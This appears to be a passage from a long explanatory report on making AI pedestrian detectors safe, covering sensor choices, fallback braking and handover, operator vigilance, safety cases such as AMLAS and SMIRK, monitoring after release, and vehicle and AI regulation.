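The best argument for using cameras alone is that a car needs excellent vision anyway, because traffic lights, signs, lane markings and a police officer's gestures are all meant to be seen. A company may therefore do better to put its effort into vision. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has also argued that extra sensors create a new problem when their readings conflict with the cameras'. A car that brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle will brake for false detections, but one that brakes only when the sensors agree will miss more real obstacles. Extra sensors can also drift out of alignment, and they cost money. A cheaper system can go into more cars, which then collect more examples of rare situations.

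Using several sensors is most useful when the camera image contains too little information. A camera-based detector has to recognise a pedestrian or infer depth from the picture, while lidar directly measures that something solid is there, even in the dark. Lidar can also support a proof like the one in Perception Simplex. No equivalent proof exists yet for a full neural detector.

For silent failures, the case for adding lidar or radar is more convincing. A camera-only car can check its detector against depth and motion estimated from the same images, which may reveal an unfamiliar object, but glare or darkness can spoil both the detection and the check. A car with lidar isn't necessarily safer overall, since a badly aligned sensor or a poor voting rule could cancel the advantage. A maker that leaves out lidar and radar has to show that its cameras alone meet the whole requirement, or that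 the car reliably slows down when they can't see.

### Listening for a car behind a building

A building can block cameras, lidar and radar, but sound can still travel round the corner. *Evidence of Absence* (Xu and Sankar, 2026) describes a system that warns of a hidden vehicle when microphones detect one approaching and the camera shows nothing. The study used recordings from 56 microphones on the roof of a car at five blind junctions.

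Xu and Sankar's system detected 88% of 42 hidden approaches, on average 1.69 seconds before the vehicle came into view. A version of an earlier acoustic method had the same detection rate but produced 185 false alarms an hour, compared with 107 for the new system. These rates come from only about six minutes of recordings without a hazard, in which the earlier method produced about 19 false alarms and the new system about 11. The 95% interval for the new system's rate is 19 to 214 an hour, which includes the earlier method's rate.

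Even 107 false alarms an hour means one every 34 seconds. Detection fell to 29% when the car carrying the microphones was moving, because its own noise drowned out the other vehicle. Bicycles and electric cars are also hard to hear. The channel isn't fully independent of the camera, since heavy rain can dirty the lens and add noise at the same time.

### How long each response takes

A warning of 1.69 seconds gives a car time to start braking but is too short for many drivers to take over. In the table below, the braking times follow from the speed and deceleration, and the times for operators and rangers are only illustrative:

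| Response | Time needed | Time available | Risk it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking from 50 km/h | 2 seconds | 1 to 3 seconds | The car behind hits it |
| Gentle stop from 100 km/h | 9 seconds | Enough if the camera degrades on a clear road | The car stands in a live lane |
| Handover to the driver | 2 to 26 seconds | 1.2 seconds at most in Tempe | A startled driver swerves |
| Check by a security operator | 10 to 60 seconds | 30 seconds as someone crosses a yard | Police confront the wrong person |
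| Review and ranger patrol | 30 minutes or more | Depends on how far the poachers have to walk | Rangers walk into an ambush, or leave another area unguarded |

### Slowing and stopping

Slowing down is often the best first response to an uncertain alarm. Braking at 7.5 m/s², a car needs 12.9 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 8.2 metres from 40 km/h. The lower speed also gives the sensors more time to confirm or dismiss the alarm.

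Hard braking carries more risk. Suppose two cars travel at 100 km/h, one second (28 metres) apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both brake equally hard, the second car hits the first, because it needs a gap of 42 metres to avoid a collision. If the first car slows at only 3 m/s², the second has time to stop behind it. A gentle response therefore suits a warning that the camera is degraded, while hard braking should require evidence of something in the car's path.

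After a gentle stop, the car may be standing in a traffic lane, perhaps in the fog that caused the alarm. Pulling over would be safer if the space beside the car were known to be clear, but the output of a detector that has just failed is poor evidence of that.

A fallback manoeuvre can cause harm if it relies on a picture of the scene that is already wrong, as happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 6 metres. An investigation for the company found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

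Perception Simplex avoids this problem because its only response is to brake. It can't steer around an obstacle or choose a safer place to stop, and Bansal and colleagues leave both to later work.

### Handing over to a driver

In a driving simulator, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. People react faster in an emergency, but they can have their hands on the wheel before they understand the situation. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds before the car begins to stop by itself. At 100 km/h, the car travels 278 metres in that time.

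A handover to the driver can work for a hazard that builds up slowly, such as thickening fog, but not for a pedestrian the detector misses at 40 metres, because a car travelling at 50 km/h reaches her in under three seconds. A car that hands over control therefore has to keep slowing, or at least keep its independent braking active, until the driver has responded.

### Operators, reviewers and rangers

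A security operator usually has more time than a driver, but long hours with few real events make people miss things. In experiments in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals detected fewer of them after about half an hour. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching images for particular objects missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did.

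If operators dismissed real alerts at the higher rate, a monitor with 90% coverage would lead to a response in only 63% of dangerous misses (0.9 × 0.7). Trained staff may do better than volunteers in a laboratory. A site can find out by inserting staged intrusions and counting how many its operators act on.

The operator's decision also has to reach whoever acts on the alert. In October 2025, Omnilert's software, which Antioch High School also used, flagged a student's crisp packet as a possible gun at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland. Security staff reviewed the alert and correctly cancelled it, but the principal didn't know and had already passed it on. Armed police responded and handcuffed the student, putting him in danger.

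In a reserve, sending doubtful images to a reviewer makes sense if the review is short compared with the journey. Suppose poachers pass a camera 3 kilometres from a group of rhinos and walk towards them at 5 km/h, arriving in 36 minutes. A patrol 15 kilometres away, driving at 30 km/h, needs 30 minutes. A five-minute review leaves one minute to spare, and a ten-minute review makes the patrol late. The reserve could send the patrol at once and call it back if the reviewer sees only an antelope, but each false alarm would then take rangers away from somewhere else.

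## Making the safety case and keeping it valid

By now the team has a hazard analysis, a limit on misses, test reports, backdoor scans and monitor trials, but none of these alone shows that the detector is safe enough to use. A safety case combines them into an argument that starts with a claim about the system, splits it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence that an outsider can check.

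### AMLAS: six stages for a learned component

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for components that learn from data. It comes from the University of York and has six stages:

1. *Scope.* The team decides which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet. Its share can be smaller if a driver or another sensor can make up for a miss, but the team has to allow for people who trust automation too much.
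2. *Requirements.* The team turns these into properties it can measure. For example, "identify pedestrians in their correct position" becomes a rule that no box may be more than 10% larger than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.
3. *Data.* The team specifies what the images must show, then collects separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. *Learning.* Developers train the model, check it on the internal test images and record why they chose it.
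5. *Verification.* Testers who work independently of the developers check the model on images that played no part in its development.
6. *Deployment.* Engineers install the model, test the whole system in realistic scenarios, and monitor the assumptions behind the tests. If the tests covered only daylight, for instance, the car has to measure the light and hand back control at dusk.

At the end of each stage, the team adds a part of the argument as a diagram of claims and evidence.

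AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given, including the acceptable level of risk. If the hourly target is wrong, the component can pass every stage and still be unsafe. The method also includes a claim that the component keeps meeting its requirements in operation, but leaves the supporting argument to other guidance. Security requirements belong in the case only if they affect safety. A backdoor that hides pedestrians affects safety, so the team should add a requirement against it at the second stage.

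### SMIRK: a complete case for a simulated car

SMIRK is an open-source emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) publishes the system's whole AMLAS safety case, which has 34 parts. The stated conditions are narrow: a country road in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who is upright.

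In Borg and colleagues' pedestrian braking system, a radar first finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A YOLOv5 detector then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the object resembles the training images. This network, an autoencoder, compresses the picture and tries to rebuild it, which works badly for unfamiliar objects. If the rebuilt picture differs too much from the original, the system doesn't brake. Borg and colleagues added this check, which they call a safety cage, to stop the car braking for things like traffic cones, because a driver can brake for a missed pedestrian but can't counteract needless hard braking.

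A separate company tested the model on simulated pedestrians that the developers had not used:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m, per image | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m, per image | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with at least two misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

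With the safety cage on, SMIRK fails a written requirement that allows two or more misses in no more than 1% of runs. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, but the testers checked this result against a limit of 3%.

The safety cage also raised misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. About 92% of the extra misses involved one figure, a male construction worker. The developers had trained the model on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the worker probably looked unfamiliar to the autoencoder. The project's log of known errors covers half-visible pedestrians, distant children and the autoencoder's poor results at close range, but not the construction worker. The overall limit of 7% was too loose to reveal the problem.

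Once the safety cage rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, and SMIRK has no display or sound to tell the driver. The monitor itself therefore causes silent failures, which affect people whose jobs may involve standing in the road.

In 25 tests of the whole SMIRK system with pedestrians, the car always began braking as early as possible but still hit the pedestrian twice. In one test, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit her at almost its full speed of 16 m/s. In the other, the car had slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s when it hit the pedestrian. Even if the 25 tests were a random sample of encounters, they would show only that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 11% of encounters.

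Borg and colleagues did not test SMIRK with a real camera or on a real road, and they warn against using it in a real vehicle. The simulated radar gave every pedestrian the same signature, so the tests can't show whether a real radar would detect a small child. The safety case covers neither attacks nor people sitting or lying on the road. It also assumes that an attentive driver will brake if the system misses a pedestrian, an assumption that failed in Tempe.

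### Defeaters: written reasons for doubt

A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the consultancy Adelard, make defeaters a central part of *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, which they wrote for the British defence laboratory Dstl. They distinguish two kinds, and SMIRK provides an example of each:

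- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false. SMIRK's requirements include identifying pedestrians whatever their appearance. With the safety cage on, it missed the construction worker in 3.8% of images and the woman in 0.1%.
- An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. The only child in SMIRK's test images is a boy in jeans and a sweatshirt, so good results for him are weak evidence about other children.

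The team can answer a defeater with new evidence, a narrower claim or a change to the design, or explain why it doesn't apply. Bloomfield and colleagues list typical sources of doubt, such as an untreated hazard, personal bias and too few tests. They also suggest writing a counter case to try to refute the claim. Researchers are still working out how to quantify the remaining doubt, so engineers usually have to judge whether a defeater still matters.

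The templates also include *side claims*, which explain why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. Without them, a case can consist entirely of true statements and still fail to establish the larger claim.

### What UL 4600 adds

AMLAS covers one component. UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for the safety case of a whole autonomous product, such as a driverless car, including its maintenance and the people around it. It gives long lists of hazards and common mistakes that the case has to address, and it requires an independent assessment. It doesn't set a maximum miss rate or prescribe a design.

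UL 4600 also asks for *safety performance indicators*, measurements taken during use that would show that a claim has become false. For a detector, one indicator could be confirmed pedestrian misses per 100,000 encounters. The maker sets a threshold in advance and reopens the claim if the rate exceeds it.

### A short argument for a pedestrian detector

This example continues with the invented requirement of 1 miss in 100,000 encounters. The main claim is that silent misses of pedestrians cause harm at most once in 10 million hours on city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in dry weather and rain.

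| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The limit of 1 in 100,000 follows from the hourly target | Counts of pedestrians on the planned routes, and simulations of what happens after a miss | The simulated drivers pay more attention than real ones |
| The detector meets the limit | 300,000 labelled encounters without a miss, in realistic proportions | The annotators overlooked the same people as the detector |
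| The model has no backdoor that hides pedestrians | Supplier's records, a hash of the model file and two different scans | Neither scan can find this kind of trigger |
| The monitor flags 90% of misses in time | Replays of known misses, grouped by cause | The monitor uses the same camera image and fails in the same darkness |
| The car responds safely to an alarm | Track tests with traffic behind the car | Repeated false alarms lead the driver to switch the system off |
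| The car recognises when it has left the stated conditions | Tests with snow and at higher speeds | Snow builds up too gradually to trigger the check |

Suppose the team investigates the defeater about darkness and finds that the monitor catches 95% of misses in good light but only 40% on unlit streets, where half of all misses happen. Coverage is then 67.5% instead of 90%. To keep the same hourly target, the detector may miss only 1 in 325,000 encounters. Showing this takes about 975,000 encounters without a miss, so the existing test is no longer enough. The team can collect more data, improve the monitor, or remove unlit streets from the stated conditions.

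A lidar checker that doesn't use the camera model would address the defeater about backdoors better than more scanning, which can't fully answer it. The team could then claim that, at speeds up to the checker's limit, a backdoor in the camera model can't by itself prevent the car from braking for a standing adult.

A side claim would also show that none of the six sub-claims covers a pedestrian who carries an adversarial patch. The team has to add a sub-claim about patches or state that the main claim excludes them.

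### Whether safety cases encourage wishful thinking

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather engineers looked for ways the system could be unsafe.

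The loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board, supports her criticism. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that a type with decades of service was safe anyway.

Defenders usually reply that a well-run safety case requires people to write down their doubts. Defeaters and counter cases make it the reviewers' job to try to prove the claim wrong, and an independent assessor has less reason to want the product approved. Haddon-Cave himself recommended reforming safety cases rather than abolishing them.

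SMIRK provides some evidence for both sides. Several organisations worked on its safety case and academic reviewers read it, yet the published version tests one requirement against a limit three times looser than the written one. Outsiders can find the discrepancy because the team published its requirements alongside its results, but they couldn't do so if a company kept its case confidential. Defeaters also don't help much if the people who choose them want the product released, so someone outside the project should be able to add them.

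### A smaller case for a school or a reserve

A school or a wildlife reserve can't collect 300,000 encounters or employ a safety team. It can still write a case of a page or two, built around trials that its own staff can run:

| | School weapon detector | Ranger alert |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Staff get an alert within 10 seconds when someone holds a gun in view of a camera | A ranger gets an alert within 5 minutes when someone crosses the watched line at night |
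| Evidence | After-hours trials with a replica in each room, agreed with the police | Staff cross the line on randomly chosen nights |
| Defeater about the trials | Testers hold the replica in plain view | Testers walk upright and don't try to hide |
| Defeater about the equipment | Someone has moved a camera or blocked its view | A camera has a flat battery, so it sends no alerts |
| Answer | Vary how testers carry the replica, and check each camera's view every week | Include people who try to get past, and have each camera send a daily signal |

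If the system raises an alert in time in all of 59 independent trials, run on different days and at different cameras, the owner can be 95% confident that it does so in at least 95% of such cases.

The vendor may update the detector over the internet without telling anyone, so the contract should require notice of each update and let the owner repeat the trials or go back to the old version. A vendor's test report is useful for choosing a product, but it is based on images from other buildings and can't show what these cameras will miss.

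### Finding misses after release

A silent miss raises no alarm, so a maker that reviews only alarms and crashes will rarely find one. A recorder that saves images only after an alarm or a crash deletes the evidence of silent misses that don't lead to a crash.

As in an audit of test data, the maker needs a random sample of recordings in which the detector reported nobody, as well as recordings with signs of trouble, such as sudden braking. Reviewers can run a slower, better detector over all these recordings before looking at them.

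In an invented example, a fleet records a million short clips in which the detector reported nobody. Of these, 10,000 show signs of trouble, and reviewers who watch them all find 40 missed pedestrians. They also watch a random 1% of the other 990,000 clips and find one more. That one represents about 100, so the estimated total is 140, rather than the 40 the maker would have reported without the random sample.

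The estimate is uncertain because most of it comes from a single clip, and the 95% upper limit is over 500. More random clips would narrow the range. But storing them means keeping pictures of people who never consented, so the maker should blur faces where it can and delete clips after review.

A single confirmed miss doesn't disprove a claim about rates. If 1,000 cars each drive two hours a day and meet 10 pedestrians an hour, they have 600,000 encounters in 30 days. A limit of 1 miss per 100,000 encounters allows an average of six misses in that time. If reviewers confirm 15, the maker should reopen the claim at once, because a detector that just meets the limit has only about a 1 in 700 chance of missing 15 or more. The true number of misses is probably higher, since reviewers find only some of them.

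To help investigators find the cause of each confirmed miss, the maker should keep the original image, the hash of the model file, the confidence threshold, the monitor's output and the time the detector first found the person, if it ever did. Drivers, security staff and rangers also need an easy way to report a near miss, and the maker should pass serious reports on to everyone who uses the same model.

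### Which update reopens which claim

| Change | Claims to reopen |
|---|---|
| Retrained model, or one compressed to run on a cheaper chip | Miss rate, backdoors and monitor coverage |
| New confidence threshold | Miss rate, monitor coverage and false alarms |
| New camera, lens or mounting | Miss rate, monitor coverage and recognition of the stated conditions |
| New monitor | Monitor coverage and response to alarms |
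| New tracker, planner or brakes | Response to alarms, and the deadline for finding a pedestrian, on which the miss rate and coverage depend |
| New city | Encounters per hour, miss rate and monitor coverage |
| Newly published attack | Backdoors or patches, although nothing in the car has changed |

Hawkins and colleagues require the team to repeat the deployment stage for every update. The full miss-rate test is harder to repeat because it takes 30,000 hours of driving. Hawkins and colleagues mention *shadow deployment* as one way to test a new system. The new system runs on live data while a stable one stays in control. The 1,000 cars in the example would collect 300,000 encounters in 15 days.

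The car would have to record encounters in which the two models disagree, and someone would have to check which one was right. This doesn't reveal people both models miss, so the maker still needs a random sample and a second sensor. The maker should also compare the models encounter by encounter, because a new model that misses fewer people overall may have started to miss wheelchair users.

### What approval rules require

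The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, as reported in Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Makers have to give structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). That is close to requiring a safety case. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists further duties:

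- an audited safety management system that covers the product's whole life
- test tools, including simulators, that meet credibility criteria
- performance that at least matches a competent human driver
- monitoring and reporting after release
- a device that stores safety-relevant data

"No unreasonable risk" isn't a number, so a maker still has to derive and defend its own limit on misses.

The UN placed the same rules under two agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no such provision, as AFP explains in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A UN official told AFP that he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, while WAM gave a date about a month after the vote. The rules don't cover driver assistance systems, such as Tesla's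 supervised FSD and the emergency braking in ordinary cars, which fall under other UN regulations.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI, including risk management, data quality, record keeping and human oversight. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

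Most of these duties don't apply directly to cars. Cars fall under vehicle-approval law, and the Act requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A camera that only looks for guns or poachers doesn't clearly match any of the listed uses, although adding face recognition could change that.

In the United States, no federal agency approves a car's detector before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards, as in the Tesla case. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. A silent miss appears in those reports only if it leads to such a crash. Some states add their own rules, such as California's permit requirement for driverless cars.

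### Driving networks without an object list

Some driving systems have no separate detector. A single neural network takes in camera images and produces steering and braking commands, or a path for the car to follow. Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia described an early version that steered a car in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). A network like this may produce no list of detected objects, in which case testers can't measure recall.

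Supporters can point out that an object list also causes failures. In Tempe, the software lost the woman's direction of travel whenever her label changed. A network that never has to choose a label could avoid that error.

One way to address the testing problem is to measure what the car does. Testers can run the same simulated scene twice, once with a pedestrian in the road and once without her. If the car drives identically both times, the network has ignored her. Testers can then count ignored pedestrians per encounter, much as they would count misses. They need both runs because the car may slow for another reason, such as a parked van.

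Developers can also train the network to produce an object list as an extra output. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang et al., 2023) describes a similar design, in which the network includes stages for detecting and tracking objects. The list helps engineers find faults, but a correct list doesn't prove that the car will act on it. The network could list a pedestrian and still plan a path through her. Testers would have to remove her from the network's internal data and check that the path changes.

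A third reply is to add an independent checker. Perception Simplex compares lidar obstacles with an object list, but a similar checker could compare them with the planned path and brake if one lies on it. For stationary obstacles, this is probably the strongest of the three replies, because it doesn't depend on understanding the network. But it doesn't establish whether the network will predict that a pedestrian on the pavement is about to step out.

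A team could still use AMLAS by treating the whole driving network as the component. The requirement would then be to slow down in time rather than to find a pedestrian. Testing would be harder, because whether the car has to slow down depends on its speed, the road and the traffic as well as the pedestrian.
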